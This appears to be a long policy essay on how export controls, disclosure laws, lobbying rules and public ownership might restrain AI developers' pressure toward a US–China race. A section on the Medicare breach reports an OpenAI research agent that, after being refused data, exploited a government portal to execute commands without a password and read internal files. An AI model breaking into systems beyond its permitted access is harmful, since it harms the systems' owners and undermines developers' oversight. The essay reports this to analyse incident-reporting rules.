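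Regulators often consult an industry before they write rules for it. It is less common for buyers to send in edits, through the seller, to rules meant to restrict their conduct. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* also cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Nvidia reportedly gave $25 million towards Trump's new White House ballroom. Huang testified that the White House had asked for the money, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He also said that he regularly deleted his messages, including those with Trump. The Nye Committee could read arms makers' correspondence with one another, but today's investigators may find much of the equivalent record gone.

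Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of affairs, one of them with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean Nvidia customer that American authorities were investigating over possible chip smuggling. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, following lobbying by Trump on his behalf. The rule on rented chips came out four days after the resignation, but lawyers had long expected it, so the scandal probably wasn't its main cause.

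### The government's share

Accounts differ on how the government collects its 25 per cent. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, by Eastland and Ford, describes it as a cut of the revenue under the January rule. Financial Express, citing Reuters, describes it as a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China.

The tariff account fits the rest of the arrangement better. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, and requiring tests in an American laboratory brings them into the country. The government raised tariffs in parallel on chips covered by the same performance thresholds, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxed the chips on their way in. If the tariff applied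 to the full sale price, the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would have brought in about $600 million.

Between the wars, the War Department favoured arms exports because foreign orders kept its suppliers in business. A government that takes a share of sales has a cruder reason to approve them, because each refusal costs it money. So far there is little sign that the money decided the outcome. The sum, $600 million a quarter, is trivial for the federal government, and BIS approved only about 26 per cent of the chips that companies asked to sell. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 out of about 950,000, although Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they requested.

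The November rule is weaker evidence of the government's disinterest than it appears, because the government had little revenue of its own at stake. No American tariff applies to a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expected no overall loss because other customers were waiting for its chips.

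Kessler's defence of the sales resembles the interwar problem more than the payment does. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, he said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The official in charge of restricting exports was also arguing that they were good for the industry. He could have held that view without any payment, so abolishing the 25 per cent share would not remove the conflict.

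The proposed AI Overwatch Act would instead take some of the decision away from him by treating advanced chips more like weapons and letting Congress block licences for countries such as China. Legislators would have a different conflict of interest, because AI companies and their investors help fund congressional campaigns.

### Ten thousand chips

Suppose a Chinese AI company wants to use 10,000 H200s, about as many as several large Chinese internet companies each obtained in 2026, according to Financial Express. It could import the chips, rent them abroad, or download a model that someone else has trained.

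Nvidia needs a licence to ship the chips to China. Export licensing was designed for this kind of transaction, in which a physical product crosses a border to a named buyer. If the buyer wants the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, the January rule is stricter and presumes refusal.

A licence can still fail if the buyer is a front or resells the goods, as in Miles Sherover's supposed sale of aircraft to Air France. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, who questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath in December, Huang acknowledged that some American chips had been diverted to China but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's.

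BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. The November rule requires a licence if a data centre provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Ten thousand H200s have about 160 million TPP, more than 13 times the threshold.

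The chip supplier needs the licence if it knows about the Chinese customer when it ships the chips. If the data centre takes on the customer later, its operator must apply. Operators already serving such customers had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. If an operator will not say who its customers are, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system. A company could therefore rent about 700 chips in each of 15 unconnected data centres without exceeding the threshold. The company would struggle to train a large model on scattered chips, but it could use them to run a finished model for its customers.

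The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clear authority over rented computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule without the Act.

No export licence is needed if a developer publishes a model's weights and a Chinese company downloads them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November rule deleted the controls on weights that the Diffusion Rule had introduced. Even the Diffusion Rule exempted published weights.

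Published model weights have no named buyer, and nobody can recall the copies, so a government could intervene only before publication. Aircraft designs licensed to the Soviet Union created a similar problem in the 1930s. Chip controls still have some effect, because a company that downloads the weights needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than it would have needed to train one.

| Transaction | Licence before November 2026? | Licence now? |
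|---|---|---|
| Nvidia ships 10,000 H200s to a company in China | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia ships them to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Nvidia ships them to an American company's data centre in Malaysia, for non-Chinese customers | No | No, but monthly reports |
| A Malaysian data centre rents all 10,000 to a Chinese company | Unsettled | Yes |
| A developer publishes its model's weights | No | No |

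### Sales abroad and speed at home

An export licence can stop a company from arming both sides of a rivalry, but among today's companies this mainly applies to Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic try to influence the American government mostly through lobbying and political spending, which require no export licence.

Chip controls can even help American developers move faster. Under the January rule, an exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, which helps any American company waiting for chips. The controls also make it harder for Chinese competitors to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI may sincerely believe that the controls protect national security, but the two companies give up very little by supporting them.

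The November rule restricts whom AI developers can serve, but not how quickly they build their next models. It covers foreign data centres whose customers use the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to two law firm guides, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An American developer that uses a large data centre in Malaysia to serve a Chinese company could therefore cause the data centre to need a licence.

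To slow AI development at home, a government would need powers over training or release, which an export office does not have. Dario Amodei asked Congress to create one such power, the authority to halt dangerous models.

Export controls might indirectly reduce the pressure if they made Americans less afraid of losing to China, but there is little sign of this so far. The chip controls had been in force for more than two years when OpenAI's Chris Lehane told the White House that America's lead was narrowing.

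### Do chip controls intensify the competition?

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry faster, because a ban on Nvidia gives Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. Experts interviewed for Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) also predicted that tighter controls would speed up Chinese alternatives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the state-run Global Times both have reasons to make this case, so their predictions are weak evidence.

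China's behaviour is better evidence. When Washington began to allow H200 sales, Beijing restricted imports and encouraged companies to use Chinese processors instead. This hurt Chinese companies, which wanted far more American chips than they could get. The government apparently cared more about independence from American suppliers than about its companies' immediate progress. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

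China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so American export controls did not necessarily cause its push for independence from American suppliers. The controls may have convinced China's leaders that they could never rely on those suppliers, or the leaders may have wanted independence anyway. Either way, China did not abandon the effort when the United States relaxed the controls in 2026.

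Supporters reply that the controls slow China down. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese chips were not yet good enough or plentiful enough to replace American ones. Companies that could buy equivalent chips at home would also have little reason to rent them in Malaysia. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

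Controls on chip-making equipment are also an answer to the point about Huawei, because a protected market is worth much less to the company if its suppliers can't buy the machines to make advanced chips. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that these controls were crucial to America's lead. Amodei has argued that selling American chips to China would help the Chinese chip industry, the opposite of what Huang predicts.

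Each side may be right about a different period. Controls can slow Chinese developers for several years while making their government more determined to compete. If China eventually makes its own advanced chips, American licences will lose most of their effect, just as the arms embargo of 1935 did little harm to Italy, which made its own weapons. The evidence that controls slow China now is stronger than the evidence that they caused its push to make its own chips. There is no good evidence that they have made either government less inclined to compete.

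The argument that controls provide time also depends on how the leading country uses that time. Anthropic postponed training to work on safety, but Trump has ruled out slowing down. If American developers use their lead only to build faster, holding China back will not make the competition safer.

### An embargo on military AI services

Congress could instead copy the automatic arms embargo of 1935 and require AI developers to stop serving both armies once a war began between two foreign states. As with arms, this would leave companies less to lobby for.

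An embargo would work better on some AI services than it did on guns. A country planning an attack can stockpile weapons in advance, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers could cut off the country's access within hours. However, an army with a copy of the model on its own computers could keep using it, so a well-prepared aggressor would get a copy before attacking.

Defining a military service would also be hard. Armies can use the same general-purpose model to translate documents, write software, plan deliveries and choose targets. A narrow embargo would leave out much of what helps an army fight, as the 1935 law left out oil, while a broad one might also cut off hospitals and government offices. The November chip rule avoids a similar problem by exempting only systems built and used exclusively to recommend products or content, a test that a general-purpose model could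 never pass.

The old objection to impartial embargoes also applies. In a war like Russia's against Ukraine, the ban would mainly hurt Ukraine, because American companies are not supplying the Russian army. A president who disliked that result could decline to declare that a war existed, as Roosevelt did when Japan invaded China. An export embargo also would not affect the developers' work for the US Defense Department, which gives them their strongest reason to encourage military competition.

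An AI developer can use its contracts to forbid a particular use, such as controlling weapons, for every customer, including its own government, in peace as well as in war. The developer then does not have to choose between sides in a war or treat an aggressor and its victim alike.

But a company can change its mind, as OpenAI and Google did about military work. Google banned the use of its technology for weapons after employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, according to the AI Now Institute. It later dropped the ban despite continued employee protests. A powerful customer may also resist a company's limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, and a less scrupulous competitor can offer to take over the contract.

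A law that set the same limits for every developer would remove that competitor's advantage. But it would have to bind the US government as a customer, so the government would have to accept limits on its own armed forces, which neither the chip rules nor the interwar embargo required.

### Who would have to join?

The United States can enforce chip controls over much of the world without a treaty. It claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and it kept that claim in the November rule. But it needs help from Taiwan, where factories make Nvidia's chips, and from the Netherlands and Japan, which produce essential chip-making machines. A bill called the MATCH Act would press allies to stop servicing such machines in China.

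Export controls also depend on cooperation from the countries that host data centres. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Such governments may be less willing to cooperate if Washington collects a share of the price of chips sold to China, because it would be asking them to give up business that it had allowed its own companies to pursue.

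Together, these countries could hold China back, but an agreement to limit the pace of AI development would need both China and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Licensing model weights would also need both countries. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, so users could still download Chinese models if the United States banned publication.

Britain was waiting for nine countries before its ratification of the 1925 convention could take effect. Here there are only two, the United States and China, but each is the other's main reason for refusing to slow down. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies came into force.

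## Can registration and disclosure rules restrain AI developers?

Export licences mostly restrain chip makers, whereas registration and disclosure laws apply to AI developers themselves. By the end of 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had each passed such a law. These laws require developers to explain how they manage the dangers of their own models, but not to disclose what they tell governments about foreign rivals, so the laws do little to reduce escalatory pressure.

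### What developers must publish and report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

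Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary that names no company.

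Few events count as critical safety incidents. The law lists four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

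Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that cause harm. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act copied the definition but shortened the deadline to 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

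New York also added a form of registration, much as Congress did for arms firms in 1935. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, while one listed on a stock exchange need only name an owner with at least 50 per cent. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

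The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the smallest revenue that brings a company under the rule. Arms firms that failed to register in 1935 risked prison sentences for their managers and the loss of federal orders. New York's penalties for other violations are higher, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one, but the original bill would have allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

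Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law also takes effect in January 2027, though many duties begin a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It adds an annual audit by an outside firm.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and allows larger fines. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents that regulators can demand. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about it before training ends. The developer must also report serious incidents "without undue delay".

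| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports | Incidents, risks of internal use | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, and a list of filers | The same, and contact details | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same documents as in California, and a redacted audit | Incidents, risks of internal use | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
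| EU AI Act | Training-data summary, list of systemic-risk models | Technical documents, incidents | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3 per cent of world turnover, whichever is higher |

The Illinois penalty figures come from Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), which described the bill shortly before the governor signed it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of that revenue, while the European maximum is $600 million, or 3 per cent. The state fines alone are unlikely to deter a company of that size.

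### Who checks the companies

From 2028, Illinois will make each large developer hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a developer's auditor access to unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on site and forbid note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

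These audits will test whether a developer follows the rules, many of which it writes itself. A developer with an undemanding safety framework could pass easily. Auditors will also have no reason to examine its lobbying, because the framework deals with the dangers of the developer's models.

A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, but the enacted law does not require them. The draft delayed the audits until 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

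In September 2026 California passed a law to register AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with state law without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state will publish each auditor's qualifications and methods and take complaints about misconduct. But the law does not require developers to hire an auditor, and the auditor's report goes to the company that paid for it.

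An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the developer soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient. The Nye Committee saw a similar problem in officials who shared the arms firms' interest in orders.

The US government has relied on promises from AI developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and *Forbes* reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

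A voluntary arrangement can still work. Cordell Hull's 1938 request to aircraft makers did, but his officials could see from licence applications who was complying. It will be harder to tell from outside whether a board committee has made an AI company more careful. The government also has less reason to press the companies, since Trump has said he doesn't want them to slow down.

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to accept closer scrutiny than any of the American laws require. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could notice a dangerous experiment while it is running, months before an annual auditor arrives.

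A company can withdraw access it has voluntarily granted to embedded evaluators. To be sure of seeing what the company wanted to hide, evaluators would need legal powers like the Nye Committee's. They would also need a wider remit to see what its policy staff told officials.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct an incident on 19 June 2026, Australian time. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, then read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached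 patients' records.

OpenAI did not notice the breach for almost eight weeks. It found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs after the discovery that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public address for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

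The agency read the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email, a delay for which Australia itself was responsible.

If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the reporting deadlines would have fallen as follows.

| Rule | Deadline | Did it cover the breach? |
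|---|---|---|
| California | 27 August | Almost certainly not; no death, injury or known deception of OpenAI |
| New York | 15 August | No; not yet in force, and the same definition |
| Illinois | 15 August | No; not yet in force, and the same definition |
| EU code of practice | 17 August | Probably not; an unreleased model under test |
| OpenAI's actual notice | 10 September | Voluntary |

The European date comes from the AI Act's code of practice, which gives developers that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act itself largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and the breach did no known harm in Europe.

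Only California's law, of the three state laws, was in force, and the breach does not fit any of the four kinds of incident that law covers. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. The agent broke into someone else's server, but published accounts do not suggest that it deceived OpenAI to evade the company's controls. A law that covered loss of control without requiring an injury might have applied.

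Even then, OpenAI would have reported to California, not to Australia. California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office may also share reports it receives with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government. None of these laws requires a developer to notify the organisation whose computers its agent has entered.

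The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. A 72-hour rule would have removed most of the reporting delay, but it would not have made OpenAI find the breach sooner. It might even give companies a reason not to look closely at what their agents have done.

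Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to disclose the breach because it wanted to understand the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he accepted that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The disclosure was therefore valuable, though late. A rule that heavily penalizes companies for admitting an incident, but not for missing one, could discourage them from looking for incidents.

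Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI cybersecurity incidents. To cover cases where a model enters a computer without permission, the duty to report would have to begin at entry, even if no one is harmed, and developers would have to notify the computer's owner first. They would also have to monitor their agents during tests.

### Safety rules and pressure on governments

An incident law of that kind would have protected Medicare, but it would not have revealed anything about how OpenAI influences governments. The American laws define the danger as something a developer's own model might do, such as help make a biological weapon, launch a cyberattack or escape control. That definition leaves out the danger a company creates by persuading Washington to race China.

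All three states forbid developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models or about how they manage that risk. If a developer told the White House, on evidence it knew was weak, that a Chinese company would have a far more powerful model within six months, the ban would not cover the statement because it concerns another company's model.

The laws are also weakest where developers work for the armed forces, the customers that give them the most reason to encourage military competition. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful federal activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

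Some of the disclosures could still help indirectly. If a developer weakened its safeguards because it feared losing to a rival, California would require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Critics could then show that competition was driving down standards. New York's list of owners might also reveal that an investor with military contracts held a large stake in a developer. California's quarterly summaries could warn officials about dangerous internal systems, but those officials don't decide how hard the United States competes with China.

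Whistleblower protection has the same limit. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific danger or a violation of the Act. A lobbyist who reported that her company was exaggerating Chinese progress would need another law to protect her. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, but only to promote "safety and transparency", and a rule about what companies tell the White House would stretch that power.

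### What lobbying disclosure shows

Federal lobbying law comes closer to addressing the problem. Companies that employ lobbyists must report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying, who lobbied for them, which subjects and bills they raised, and whether they approached Congress or particular agencies. They do not have to disclose what they asked for or which officials they met.

The reports can leave out important conversations. A company must list an employee as a lobbyist only if the employee spends at least a fifth of their time for it on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who sees the president twice a year would normally fall well below that, so Jensen Huang's meeting with Trump about chip exports did not have to appear in the reports. The law also exempts replies to a public request for comments, such as OpenAI's 2025 letter about China, which is well known because the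 company published it.

Canada requires more disclosure than the United States does. Its lobbyists must file monthly reports of meetings they arranged with senior officials, naming the official and the subject. A similar American rule would help investigators match a company's visit with a change in policy, such as the approval of H200 sales, but the reports would not record what anyone had claimed about China.

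Election-finance rules reveal more about who paid. Super PACs must name their donors and report large spending on advertisements within days. These disclosures allowed voters to learn that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had helped to fund Leading the Future. Non-profit groups that take part in politics can usually keep their donors secret, so a company can fund one with much less public disclosure.

Publicity about these gifts apparently changed one decision, when objections from OpenAI employees led Brockman to drop a further donation. The employees could object because they knew where the money had come from, but the campaign they objected to was already over.

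### A register of claims about rivals

Governments could require developers to record what they tell officials about foreign competitors. A company that told an official in a meeting that China was about to overtake the United States would file the claim, the date, the official's name and its evidence. An independent agency would keep the register and publish the entries after a delay.

This would be closer to the letters that the Nye Committee obtained than anything in the current laws. Entries in a register would be less candid than those letters, because people write differently when they expect publication. But the register would record each claim when the company made it, so later readers could check it against what happened.

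In a 2025 letter, OpenAI claimed that America's lead in AI was narrowing. A useful register entry for that claim would include how OpenAI measured the lead, how large it was a year earlier, and what result would show that it was growing again. An official could then compare the claim with independent tests of American and Chinese models. If OpenAI had told investors in the same month that it was comfortably ahead, the register would expose the contradiction.

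A written record of sources could also show when one piece of evidence had reached officials several times. Suppose three companies separately warn the Commerce Department about a Chinese model, and all three rely on the same leaked test result. An official who hears only the warnings may think that three sources agree. Such a record might also have made it harder for the Bath Iron Works to revive its discredited story about Japan.

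American law already makes it a crime to lie to federal officials about a material fact. But a vague forecast is hard to prove false, and a prosecutor can rarely prove what someone said in an unrecorded meeting. The register would help establish what was said, but it would help with vague forecasts only if officials refused to act on claims that lacked evidence.

The right to petition the government limits how far such a rule could go. The Supreme Court upheld lobbying disclosure in *United States v. Harriss* in 1954, but it read the law narrowly and stressed direct communication with members of Congress. Requiring companies to file specific claims would be more likely to survive a court challenge than banning exaggeration, although companies would surely argue that the requirement discouraged honest warnings.

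Companies could also move their claims into advertisements or newspapers, as Meta and the Bath Iron Works did. A register confined to meetings with officials would miss both. If it covered every group that a developer funds, it might include universities and researchers who have said nothing misleading. A reasonable compromise would be to cover groups that speak to officials on a developer's behalf and require the other funded groups to disclose their funding.

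True claims are the hardest cases. China does have capable AI companies, and an accurate warning about them can make a government compete harder, just as a false one can. A register can expose bad evidence, but officials must still decide how to respond when the evidence is sound.

### Could publication make the race worse?

Partial disclosure can mislead, as arms-importing countries complained in the 1920s. If American developers publish the dangerous abilities of their new models and Chinese developers do not, Chinese officials may conclude that only the Americans are racing. American officials might greatly overestimate the size of the Chinese programme.

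A register of claims could also spread fear by publishing every warning about China to people who would never have attended the original meetings. A developer might welcome the publicity. Publishing an independent assessment beside each claim would reduce this risk, and delaying publication by six months or a year would make an entry less useful for stirring up alarm before a vote.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Developers already advertise what their models can do, often in more flattering terms than a regulator would use. Without reliable information, a rival government will still guess, and it has reason to assume the worst. Disclosing safety failures and lobbying is easier to justify than disclosing detailed capabilities, because it gives foreign laboratories much less to copy.

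The Medicare case shows why the concern about secrets is reasonable. The weakness in the portal was still open when OpenAI sent its email, so an immediate public announcement could have told criminals where to look. OpenAI should have warned Services Australia privately within hours or days, and the public could have learned the details after engineers took the portal offline.

Officials also have reasons to delay publication. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to make anything public without mutual consent, according to Information Age. A law should therefore set dates for both private notice and publication, so that a company and an embarrassed government department can't agree to say nothing.

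The state laws allow a great deal of secrecy. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although they must describe and justify the redactions where they can. Incident reports stay confidential, and the yearly summaries will not identify companies. Because there are only a few large developers, officials may have to remove so much detail to hide a company's identity that readers learn very little.

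Fear of losing business to companies in countries that stayed out held back the 1925 convention. That fear is a weaker objection to disclosure laws tied to a market. New York's Act applies to any covered model developed, deployed or operated in the state. A large Chinese developer that offers a sufficiently powerful model to New Yorkers has the same duties as OpenAI, although the attorney general might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. Chinese developers that stay out of the American market are not subject to the rules.

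Since 2023, China has required many providers of public generative AI services to register their algorithms and pass security assessments, and its internet regulator publishes lists of registered services. The system exists largely to control the content these services produce for Chinese users. It does not give the US government reports on catastrophic risk like those that American companies now publish, which the Chinese government can read.

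American federal policy may threaten the state laws more than foreign competition does. According to IAPP, a White House executive order sought to limit such laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Illinois has planned for federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer will be able to comply with the state law by following federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent. The White House Accord would not qualify in its present form because it imposes no legal duties.

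### Has disclosure changed what companies do?

OpenAI changed how it handles breaches after the Medicare case became public. Kwon said the company would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had begun monitoring training in real time and that it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The earlier notice had come 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach.

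The New South Wales case is encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and one prompt notice does not establish a habit. Considerable political pressure, as well as disclosure, also preceded the reform. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Altman, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports, and the government set up a taskforce to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Kwon then had to apologise before a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) describes.

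American aircraft makers behaved similarly in 1938, when they responded more to Hull's request than to the published export figures. In both cases, the companies responded once a government had said what it wanted and they had something to lose by refusing. Australia could offer OpenAI investment and customers, or prosecute it.

OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting. It may be sincere, since a clear rule would spare it from inventing a standard during a crisis. Disclosure could also help a company far more than it hurt, if the law limited the company's liability in return. SB 3444, a separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly, proposed to protect developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety protocols and reports and followed the protocols.

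Any effect from California's law is harder to see. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. The law now requires them to keep publishing these frameworks and lets the attorney general sue if they don't follow them. The first annual summary of incidents under the law is not due until 2027, and it would not have to include a breach like the one in Australia.

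## Would public ownership or profit limits restrain AI developers?

Under disclosure laws, shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic still profit when governments buy more AI. Public ownership could remove that profit motive, and limiting profits could weaken it. But most American proposals for public ownership since 2024 have aimed either to beat China or to share the companies' gains with the public, and either aim gives the government its own reason to develop AI quickly.

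### A government crash project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would soon take charge of the most advanced AI research. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the leading companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He did not believe that a start-up could protect such a technology from Chinese spies or should be in command of it. He expected an arrangement closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to an outright seizure. A later commentary, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, dates his forecast to 2027 or 2028 and quotes him as a believer in the private sector who would almost never recommend heavy government involvement.

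In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation, as MeriTalk reported. The programme would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their orders priority. Despite the programme's name, shareholders would still have owned the companies, and the government would have bought more from them. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was then an adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

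Others have argued for a government project on security grounds. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is right, a private company's lead over China may be worth little, because China can steal the company's technology. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the government has taken direct control, and proposes seven safety features to make it less dangerous.

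The journalist Spencer Ackerman wanted nationalisation for nearly the opposite reason. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction and objected to leaving it with oligarchs while other people's jobs and freedom were at risk. Adam Thierer had already rejected government ownership that June in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution produces calls for political control on the same grounds.

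A president could not carry out Ackerman's plan alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in autumn 2026.

China's leaders would probably see an American crash project as proof that Washington was racing them. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account of national peril makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises the more practical objection that a rival that expected to lose permanently might sabotage the project rather than wait for it to succeed.

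### Shares in the companies

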